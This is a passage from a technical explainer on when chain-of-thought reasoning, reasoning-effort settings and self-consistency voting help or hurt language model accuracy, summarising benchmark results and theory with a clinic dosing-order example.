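Some of the largest effects appear in tasks that require keeping count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models find, say, the fortieth record in a long text. Thinking raised the accuracy of a Qwen model from 13.0% to 97.7% and that of Google's Gemma from 26.3% to 78.0%. At the other extreme, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how individual people would answer survey questions. Thinking changed accuracy by two points at most and made predictions 3 to 21 times slower. Results in sentiment analysis fall in between.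 In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on fine-grained emotions, but results on simpler labels were mixed.

Thinking can also do harm. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested models on letter-level tasks such as deciding whether a string is a palindrome, that is, whether it reads the same backwards. Qwen3.6-27B scored as follows on 800 strings:

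| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The published statistics imply that when the prompt included four examples, switching thinking on turned about 55 right answers wrong and only 2 wrong answers right, a difference far beyond chance. In nearly all the new errors, the model rejected a real palindrome. With no examples, thinking helped and produced the best of the six scores. The harm therefore came from combining thinking with examples, much as human-written examples harmed Mathstral. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with thinking on or off on the four tasks where it was already close to perfect. Larni and colleagues note that the switch can also change the hidden template around the prompt and the permitted length of the reply, so their comparison measures the overall effect of the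 switch, not the effect of the reasoning text alone.

### How much thinking to buy

Reasoning settings with the same name can work quite differently. Sun and colleagues explain that Qwen3 cuts the reasoning off at a limit, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models were trained to respond to a keyword, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a penalty for exceeding a token budget. Because such training mostly rewards reasoning of a certain length, it does not guarantee that a higher setting will do better on a given question.

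Higher reasoning-effort settings usually raise average scores. *Exstill* cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose score across eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting went from 25 to 100, and it used about 2.5 times as many tokens. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on company data tasks, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, and the last increase, from high to extra-high, added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max peaked at medium. Of the models tested, Qwen has the shortest context window, the amount of text a model can hold at once, and longer reasoning filled it sooner.

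The differences can be larger on unusual tasks. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to infer physical mechanisms from images. Going from low to high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but cut that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 about who stands in front of or behind whom. Accuracy rose from 77.1% with no thinking to 97.7% at low effort, and high effort added only two more points. On much longer versions, accuracy was 64.5% at low effort and 94.0% at high effort. But on logically equivalent rephrasings of those long questions, accuracy at high effort was only 65.0%.

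A higher effort setting can fail questions that a lower one solved, even when the average score rises. When Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved a net 16 more questions but failed all four attempts at five that it had solved at low effort. Sun and colleagues caution that such reversals can come from ordinary variation between runs. Their cost findings are firmer. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so the models did not stop early on easy questions.

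Turning thinking off does not always save money, at least for agents, which call the model many times per task. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call processes the growing history again, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high with thinking off.

Sun and colleagues let the models choose their own effort level from the task description, but this had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. It worked better to start at the lowest reasoning level and rerun at the highest only when a check found the result wrong. This matched or beat always using the highest level for every model and benchmark, with median savings of 41.5% on GPQA and 25.3% on AIME. The comparison favours the method, because a second attempt helps by itself and an exam benchmark comes with an answer key. The method suits work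 with a real check, such as code that must pass tests. It is less suited to judging doses in a clinic, where a check that could reliably identify wrong verdicts would make the model unnecessary.

### An order for testing

The results above suggest changing one thing at a time. For the clinic's dosing orders, that means three steps:

1. Run the bare question at the model's default setting. Read a few dozen replies and note whether calculations come before the verdict. If the provider hides the reasoning, the number of reasoning tokens on the bill will usually show whether there was any. Extract the verdict in a way that does not depend on the model copying a format, for instance with a second call that asks only for yes or no, and use the same method throughout.
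2. Keep the wording fixed and change the thinking setting. Try it off, low and at the highest level you would pay for, and record accuracy, time and total cost at each. Some models, such as Kimi K3, cannot switch it off, in which case the lowest level has to serve.
3. Keep the best setting and add the prompt, first the plain request for steps, then worked examples. Compare each with the bare question at that same setting, not with a prompt that forbids explanation. Run every version several times, and drop the addition if its gain is no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the bare question.

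## Which kinds of task gain from written steps

Written steps seem to help most when the answer depends on intermediate results that a model must compute and keep track of. The dosing order is such a task because the verdict depends on the daily total, which depends on the size and number of the doses. The question of where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day leaves little to work out, because a model either connects it with a waterfall or doesn't.

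### What published comparisons show

Most of the evidence for this rule comes from *To CoT or Not to CoT?* by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024). They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing for experiments that compared chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers, covering 264 datasets. Where a paper had tried several prompts, they took the best one for each method, which gives some protection against weak baselines. They left out voting, tree search and models with outside tools.

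Sprague and colleagues then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without considering the results. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols, such as sorting words), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9 with steps. Across the other categories, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8. They do not count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because steps take more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount, for example by combining answers to several prompts.

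Some tasks outside the three categories also gained a lot. The largest gain among them was on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed benchmark made up largely of algorithmic, arithmetic and logic problems. Solving its navigation task, for example, means counting steps. Each moral question in MMLU covers two scenarios, so a model has to judge both and combine the verdicts. A set of legal arguments, which the team had classed as answering questions about a given text, also requires substantial reasoning. Other gains, such as those on rating dialogues and on getting models to state how confident they are, are harder to explain by the reasoning involved.

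### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies without worked examples in the prompt:

| Kind of task | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
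| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions that rely on common sense and ordinary language but need more than a simple inference. Adding worked examples to the prompt barely changed which datasets gained from written steps.

The result on GPQA, which the team classed as mathematical, probably has little to do with written steps. The models averaged about 23.6% with either prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The highest score, 28.3%, came from Llama 2 7B, which had the lowest average in every category. Something in the setup probably kept the stronger models from performing to their ability. On a subset of the same questions, Meincke and colleagues found gains over direct answering for similar models.

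To check whether the smaller gains were real, Sprague and colleagues compared prompts with and without steps on 13 knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense datasets, using all 14 models. They used a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test questions at random many times to see how often the advantage of one prompt disappears. About nine of the 182 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they lowered it to 0.027%. Steps brought a significant gain in 59 comparisons, nearly a third of the total, and 26 of those were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Steps had small effects on most of these tasks, but the results don't show that they had none, because a small, real gain could easily miss such a strict threshold.

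Written steps significantly improved the scores of ten of the 14 models on StrategyQA, the set that includes the question about Aristotle's laptop. Its questions require several steps, but most steps involve recalling a fact rather than calculating. The average score across all 14 models rose from 68.7% to 73.0%. Mistral 7B improved from 55.8% to 66.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 84.5%, so the strongest models may have needed the steps less.

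MMLU mixes many subjects, so Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign, a rough marker of calculation, appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with one in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written steps. On the rest, prompts with and without steps scored almost the same. The dosing order contains no equals sign, but a model that works it out will write several. Because the split depends partly on the response, it shows where a gain arose but can't fully sort new questions before a model answers them. A separate experiment by the same team suggests that steps help mainly with carrying out a calculation, and less with planning it.

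The models in these tests date from before 2025, and none was a reasoning model. Later results broadly fit the rule. For example, turning thinking on helped greatly with counting records in a long text but hardly at all with predicting people's survey answers. Results on commonsense questions remain mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading misleads, but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes changed a correct first answer to a wrong one.

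### Why steps add computation

Written steps let a transformer carry out more operations in sequence than it has layers, so they should help most with work that is hard to do all at once. One example is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after many swaps. Each swap applies to the arrangement left by the one before, but a model that writes down the arrangement after each swap only has to work out the next one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reports experiments in which written steps greatly improved accuracy on problems of this kind, on repeated squaring and on computing the output of a logic circuit, especially for networks with few layers.

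With enough steps, the theoretical limits almost disappear. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under certain technical assumptions, transformers that take a number of steps polynomial in the input length can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of these results, adds that a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the proofs, the transformer writes the machine's state and memory into its tokens and carries out one operation at a time.

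None of this guarantees that a given prompt will help. Training may not produce the internal settings that the theorems rely on, and a model that could in principle track the cups may still make a mistake on the third swap. The limits concern inputs of growing length, but the dosing order needs only a few operations, which a large network may be able to fit into its layers without writing anything. And if a model gives the wrong answer because it doesn't know a fact, more sequential computation won't supply it.

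### What a chain of steps can cost

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, study the errors that these theorems leave out. They treat a chain as a series of sub-questions, each built from the original question and the earlier sub-questions and answers. For example, a model can multiply 7 by 26 by working out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and then 140 + 42 = 182.

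Written steps can help because each sub-question may resemble the training data even when the whole problem does not. A model that has learned only single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition can still solve 7 × 26. However, a wrong answer to one sub-question changes the ones that follow. If the model takes 7 × 2 to be 15, it computes 10 × 15 = 150, then adds 7 × 6 = 42 to get 192 instead of 182. The error grows from 1 to 10 even though every later calculation is correct.

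Zhang and colleagues prove that the average error of an answer with steps is at most the sum of two parts:

average error ≤ last-step error + path error

The last-step error is the model's error on the final sub-question when every earlier step was correct. The path error is the difference between the model's answer to that correct final sub-question and its answer to the one it reached.

The path error depends on two quantities. One, φ, measures how strongly a change in a sub-question can change the model's answer. The other, δ, measures how strongly a change in earlier questions and answers can change the next sub-question. If δ is at most 1 or φ is at least 1, the limit on the path error for a chain of *K* steps contains the factor

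1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2).

With ten steps, this factor is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, 9 if it is 1, and 511 if it is 2. Errors can therefore level off, build up steadily or grow exponentially, depending on the task and the model. These are worst-case limits, and the theory assumes that the model is given a correct way to split the problem, when in practice it usually has to find one itself. The quantities are also hard to measure for a real prompt, so the theory is more useful for understanding failures than for calculating whether steps will help.

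The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in reasoning models, whose accuracy often rises and then falls as their reasoning gets longer. The cause is still in dispute. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the fall to models' limited capacity to attend to the preceding text, rather than to errors that build up at a rate that depends on how hard the sub-tasks are. Longer reasoning may also fail more often simply because hard questions lead to it. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests models on what other people know or believe, found that limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra length caused some of them.

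### Tasks on which steps do harm

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology to find tasks where written steps might harm performance. They collected tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, grouped them into six kinds, and adapted a well-known experiment of each kind for language models. In three of the six, written steps lowered the performance of most or all models.

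Written steps made some models worse at learning an artificial grammar. In this task, a set of hidden rules generates strings of letters, and the model sees 15 of them before deciding whether a new string follows the same rules. People often recognise such strings without being able to explain how, and do worse when they try to explain. Guessing would score 50%. Across 4,400 problems, GPT-4o fell from 87.5% with direct answering to 64.4% with steps, Claude 3 Opus from 70.7% to 62.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 65.9% to 57.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

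The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is between two different models. On 440 of the grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. The team could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so the drop includes the effect of any other differences between the models. The largest drop within a single model was 23.1 points, for GPT-4o.

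In the second task, models saw a face and had to find another picture of the same person among five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse with written steps, although for one of them the difference could easily have been chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Liu and colleagues explain that recognising a face depends more on how its features are arranged than on each feature alone, but people asked to describe a face tend to list single features. A model that reasons in words may lose information about the arrangement in the same way.

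The third task was to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the number plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to learn every label when answering directly and 12.5 with steps, and with steps it often failed to finish within the limit of 15. Its accuracy with steps levelled off at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the one predictive feature. When a strongly worded prompt told it to match number plates, it did as well with steps as without, so the harm came from the kind of reasoning it used by default.

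Written steps did not consistently lower performance on the other three tasks. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction, but written steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. People also choose worse apartments when they deliberate over too many details they saw only briefly. A model's prompt contains all the details, and written steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices. On a puzzle about tilting cups of water, written steps made no significant difference.

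Liu and colleagues tested whether written steps hurt performance more on their tasks than on an ordinary selection of tasks. They compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues. In 100,000 random samples of 50 results from the larger set, the average drop in performance was never as large as theirs. Psychology is therefore a good place to look for tasks on which written steps might hurt performance, although half of the kinds of task they tried showed no consistent harm.

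Spatial questions about videos show a similar problem. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about videos of real rooms, such as how tall a stool is or which object is nearest. In their tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking for steps lowered the average score by about 4%, as did a simple form of tree of thoughts. A vote over five chains lowered it by 1.1%. Estimates of room and object size got 8% to 21% worse, while answers about the order in which objects appeared improved. The same request for steps raised the model's score on a general video test from 77.2% to 79.8%, so the wording of the request probably didn't cause the losses.

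Yang and colleagues did improve the model's accuracy on distance comparisons, from 46% to 56%, by having it first place the objects on a ten-by-ten grid. Supplying a correct grid raised accuracy to 66%. The model made better use of a written layout, even an imperfect one, than of sentences about the room.

### Does "symbolic" predict a gain?

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic, logic or a planning language. The label partly predicts which tasks gain from written steps, since they sorted the published tasks without regard to the scores and the three formal categories still gained most. It is less reliable for individual tasks.

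Written steps can bring only narrow gains even on a simple, completely formal task such as Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which blocks must be moved one at a time into given stacks. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024) tested two leading models of the time with worked examples that ranged from general to very specific. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 59.3% with examples written for one narrow class of problem, but more general examples helped much less. Even the gains from specific examples faded quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the prompt. The models failed in similar ways on extended versions of three tasks from earlier chain-of-thought research, including the coin-flip and last-letter tasks that Wei and colleagues had used. They seem to have followed the pattern of the examples without learning a general method. Writing examples narrow enough to work also takes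 a lot of human effort.

On artificial grammars, another formal task, GPT-4o did worse when it wrote out its reasoning than when it simply judged whether a new string looked similar to the examples. It had to guess the rules from 15 strings, and it was reasoning about rules it had not worked out. Steps should help with this type of task, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a suitable transformer can recognise every language of this type if it writes enough of them, but their proof concerns a network with the rules built in.

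Some of Sprague's own results also fit the labels poorly. The analytical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, are logic puzzles about, for example, who can sit next to whom. The team classed them as soft reasoning, and written steps raised the average only from 25.9% to 28.0%. MuSR, a set of long stories built around logical puzzles, counts as partly symbolic. Steps raised GPT-4o's score by 16.8 points on the murder mysteries but by only 0.4 on the questions about assigning people to teams, where ten of the 14 models did worse with steps.

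The label "symbolic" is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. When a navigation task or a pair of moral questions shows a gain, it isn't hard to find something symbolic in them. If the moral questions had shown no gain, the fact that they were about morality would have seemed enough to explain it. The rule therefore holds on average but is a weak guide to whether a particular new task will gain.

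These results better fit a more specific version, in which steps help when the model knows a procedure for the task, can carry out each part reliably, and can write down the intermediate results without losing information needed for the answer. The model had no procedure for the grammars, and the written description of the faces left out too much. In Blocksworld, the examples supplied a procedure, but the models could not extend it to taller stacks. This version was also based on known results, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

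### Questions to ask of a new task

The answers to these questions can suggest whether a test of written steps is likely to be worth the effort:

- What would you write on paper to reach the answer? If later steps depend on numbers, dates or positions that you work out along the way, as with the dosing order, expect a gain. If you would simply read the text and decide, as with most messages to a clinic, expect little.
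- Does the model know how to do the task? Read a few dozen chains and check whether it applies a sound method or invents rules to suit the case.
- Can words hold the information that matters? For pictures, layouts and sizes, a grid or map may work better than sentences.
- Do exceptions decide the answer? Suppose the clinic has a list of patients with lower limits than usual. A model that reasons from the general limit may overlook the list, as GPT-4o overlooked the number plates, so the prompt should tell it to check the list first.
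- How long is the chain, and how far would one mistake spread? If real cases need more steps than the worked examples, test the longest ones separately.
- How well does the model do without steps? Claude 3.5 Sonnet already recognised 97.8% of the faces when answering directly, so it had little to gain, and steps lowered its score to 94.8%.

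## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

A single slip, such as taking 7 × 2 to be 15, can make a chain of steps fail, but the model might not repeat it on a second attempt. Self-consistency therefore has the model solve the same question several times and returns the most common answer. This helps when wrong attempts end in different answers, but does harm when they keep ending in the same one.

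### The method

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which needs no training and no second model:

1. Write a prompt that gets the model to write steps, with or without worked examples.
2. Sample *N* replies at a temperature above zero, so that the chains can differ. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
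3. Extract the final answer from each reply and put the answers into one format, so that "3,150 mg" and "3150" count as the same.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

If the extracted answers are *y*₁, …, *y*_N, the method returns the answer *y* with the largest count:

ŷ = argmax over *y* of Σᵢ 1(*y*ᵢ = *y*)

Here 1(*y*ᵢ = *y*) is 1 if chain *i* ended in the answer *y* and 0 if it did not.

The count estimates a sum over reasoning paths. If *x* is the question and *z* a chain of steps, the total probability of an answer is

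P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

The sum covers every chain the model could write, which is far too many to list, but the share of sampled chains that end in *y* approximates it. At temperature zero, the model writes only one chain, and that chain may not lead to the answer with the largest sum.

Suppose a model has four ways of working out the daily total in the dosing order. In 34% of attempts, it wrongly counts two doses a day and gets 2,100 mg. The other three ways start with the size of a dose, the number of doses, or the daily amount per kg. The model uses each of these in 22% of attempts, and all three give the correct 3,150 mg. The wrong way is the most common of the four, but 66% of attempts reach the correct answer, so a vote will usually select it.

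Weighting the votes by the model's confidence seems to add little. When Wang and colleagues weighted each chain by its length-adjusted probability, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% with a plain vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven ways of using confidence with eight newer models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

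### The first results

Wang and colleagues tested UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of GPT-3, using the worked examples from Wei's chain-of-thought experiments. They sampled 40 chains per question, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. For the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, they compared the vote with a single chain written at temperature zero:

| Test | One chain | Vote over 40 chains | Gain in points |
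|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% | 12.5 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 3.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% | 1.7 |

The gains on the commonsense and science questions were smaller. UL2, the smallest model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. It scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, with or without a vote, since a vote can't return an answer that the model never gives.

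Variety among the chains seems to matter more than the number of votes. LaMDA scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one chain. Voting over 40 different orderings of the worked examples gave 19.2%, while voting over 40 chains sampled from a single prompt gave 27.7%. When the model wrote only equations, which leave less room for variation, voting raised its score from 5.0% to 6.5%.

Voting could also make up for accuracy lost when the model wrote out its steps. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when answering directly, 81.0% with one chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains. But direct answering used only one attempt, so the comparison doesn't show that the steps were worth the extra computation.

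### When a vote helps

Take a question with two possible labels, and suppose that each sampled answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is correct if at least three of them are:

P(vote correct) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The vote is correct about 68% of the time if *p* is 60%, but only about 32% of the time if *p* is 40%. With 25 samples, these figures become about 85% and 15%. Voting makes the model's more frequent answer more likely to be chosen, whether that answer is right or wrong.

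This formula applies to one question asked repeatedly, not to a model's average score. A model with 60% accuracy on a test might have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case voting over five samples would raise its score to 68%. Or it might always get 60 out of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong, in which case voting would change nothing because every sample would contain the same errors.

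When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority. If it appears in 40% of samples and each of 12 wrong answers appears in 5%, it will almost always win when enough samples are taken. But if one wrong answer appears in 50%, the correct answer will usually lose, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example of how much agreement among wrong answers can affect a vote. Of 20 stored answers to a question, eight are correct, and a program draws nine at random for a vote. The vote is correct 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. A record of which answers were right and wrong would be identical in both cases, so it can't show whether a vote would have worked.

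### Few labels and shared errors

Specialised classification tasks often have only a few labels, so wrong answers are more likely to match each other. If a clinic sorts its messages into routine and urgent, all wrong answers for a given message are the same. When the model labels an urgent message correctly in only 40% of samples, a majority vote over five samples is less likely to be correct than a single sample.

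Voting on something more detailed than the label can therefore help. Suppose that 40% of the chains for the dosing order reach the correct total of 3,150 mg, while the rest make various mistakes and reach several different totals below the 3,000 mg limit. A vote on the verdict wrongly approves the order by 60% to 40%, but a vote on the daily total picks 3,150 mg, which a program can then compare with the limit. This works only if the mistakes vary. If the model consistently misreads "every 8 hours", the chains that make this mistake will reach the same wrong total.

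Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, draw on earlier work to distinguish slips in reasoning, which tend to vary between samples, from gaps in knowledge, which tend to produce the same error each time. A model that lacks a legal definition or has learned a category incorrectly will probably repeat the mistake in every chain. The distinction helps in deciding where to try a vote, but Arbuzov and colleagues admit they have no measure for telling the two kinds apart in advance.

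### Less for a vote to correct

Newer models gain fewer points from voting, partly because they make fewer mistakes. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it improved up to about 10 samples and got slightly worse beyond 15. The stronger Pro model rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, using about 15 times as many tokens.

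Loo concludes that extra samples can add noise for strong models, but the evidence is thin. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so its 0.4-point decline is a single question. The decline may also have come from how the final answer was chosen, because a second model picked the most consistent answer and no program counted votes. Pro's 1.6-point gain, meanwhile, cut its error rate by four-fifths, from 2% to 0.4%.

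Gains in points can be misleading when models start with different numbers of errors. In Althoubi's experiments on MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors both for reasoning models and for the others. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they had far fewer errors left to correct.

Althoubi also compared the wrong answers of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, for example, the probability rose from 37.9% to 50.9%. This should make voting less effective. But reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

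Voting can do little for a model that is already close to perfect. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers per question from eight reasoning models on the law school admission test and found that this had no meaningful effect on performance. Most of the larger models already scored above 97% on the 1,037 questions in the main comparison.

On harder questions, the right answer is often missing from the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 samples was correct 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would have fixed fewer than half the errors. Sampling eight more chains from the same model rarely produced enough agreement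 to overturn the vote.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and compared a vote over all 64 with a single sample. The models were small and had no reasoning mode. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

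A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has ten questions:

| Questions | Chance that one sample is correct | Chance that a large vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Six hard ones, where one wrong answer is most frequent | 20% | close to 0% |
| Four easier ones, where the correct answer is most frequent | 60% | close to 100% |
| Average over all ten | 36% | about 40% |

Voting lowers the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points each on six of the ten questions and raises it by 40 points each on the other four, so the average goes up.

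The losses in Bahuguna's tests are therefore less alarming than they look as percentages. Many of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, especially for Llama, whose single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who needs one answer to every question would still have done slightly better with the vote. But the result disproves the common assumption that a vote may waste money on a given question but never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

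Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, counted rescues and harm directly for two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They compared one chain at temperature zero with a vote over five samples, on 200 questions from each of two mathematics tests. On GSM8K, voting rescued 12% of questions for Qwen2.5-0.5B and harmed 10.5%, a net gain of 1.5 points. For a compressed version of the same model on MATH-500, it rescued 4% and harmed 7%. That difference, 8 questions against 14, could easily be chance, but the harm in every comparison shows that voting can make many answers worse even when the net gain is small.

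In 80% to 90% of the harmed cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A 2–1–1–1 result is weak evidence for the leading answer, but users can't see this if the program returns only the winner.

### Agreement as a reason to answer or abstain

The vote count can also help decide whether to use an answer. If the sampled answers differ, the system can abstain and pass the question to a person. Wang and colleagues found that the share of chains that reached the winning answer was closely related to accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty.

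This can work better than using the vote to choose an answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models on 200 HotpotQA questions, with tools for searching and retrieving documents:

| Model | One run | Vote over three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
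| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

With GPT-5, a single run gives about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. Answering only when three runs agree reduces that to about 7 but leaves 45 questions for a person to answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be and how valuable the person's time is. For Gemini, abstaining on more than a third of the questions hardly improved accuracy on the rest.

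Althoubi also found that agreement among sampled answers was a strong sign of correctness. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, a randomly chosen correct answer on MATH-500 had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, counting ties as half. On the other four benchmarks, the figure was about 81%.

The evidence against relying on agreement comes mainly from hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. Agreement was always positively related to correctness, but the rank correlations ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time, barely below the 52% error rate for all its answers. The students had not asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini,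 doing so reduced the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, so agreement may be a better sign of correctness when the model has worked through the question each time.

In Bahuguna's tests, Llama's answers were correct 28.6% of the time when at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, and 30.4% when fewer than half did. The first group had only 35 questions, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that answers with more agreement were more accurate. Llama's accuracy was close to chance on this test, so agreement may reflect only a preference for a particular option.

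Strong models can also be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly by rewording or reordering a question and checking whether the answer changed. Highly consistent answers made up about 90% of all answers and contained 60% of all errors. Keeping only these answers still cut the error rate by about a third. The published counts imply that 5.8% of them were wrong, against 33.7% of the less consistent ones.

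The remaining errors were hard to remove because, in nearly 78% of them, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. The two models also shared such errors about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent, so comparing their answers would still miss many of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors repeated across all samples do not become rarer as models get larger, though other errors do. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to find answers that need checking, but consistent answers still need to be checked too.

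### What a vote costs

A vote over *N* chains uses about *N* times as many generated tokens as one chain. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10 chains, which brought most of the gain in most of their tests. When PaLM answered GSM8K questions with 40 chains each instead of one, every 1,000 questions took 39,000 extra chains and yielded 179 more correct answers, or about 220 extra chains per additional correct answer. The equivalent figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 is 875. The money may be better spent on a stronger model. Ma and Zhang found that combining a weaker model's 16 votes with eight answers from a stronger one had no clear advantage over a vote on the stronger model's eight answers alone.

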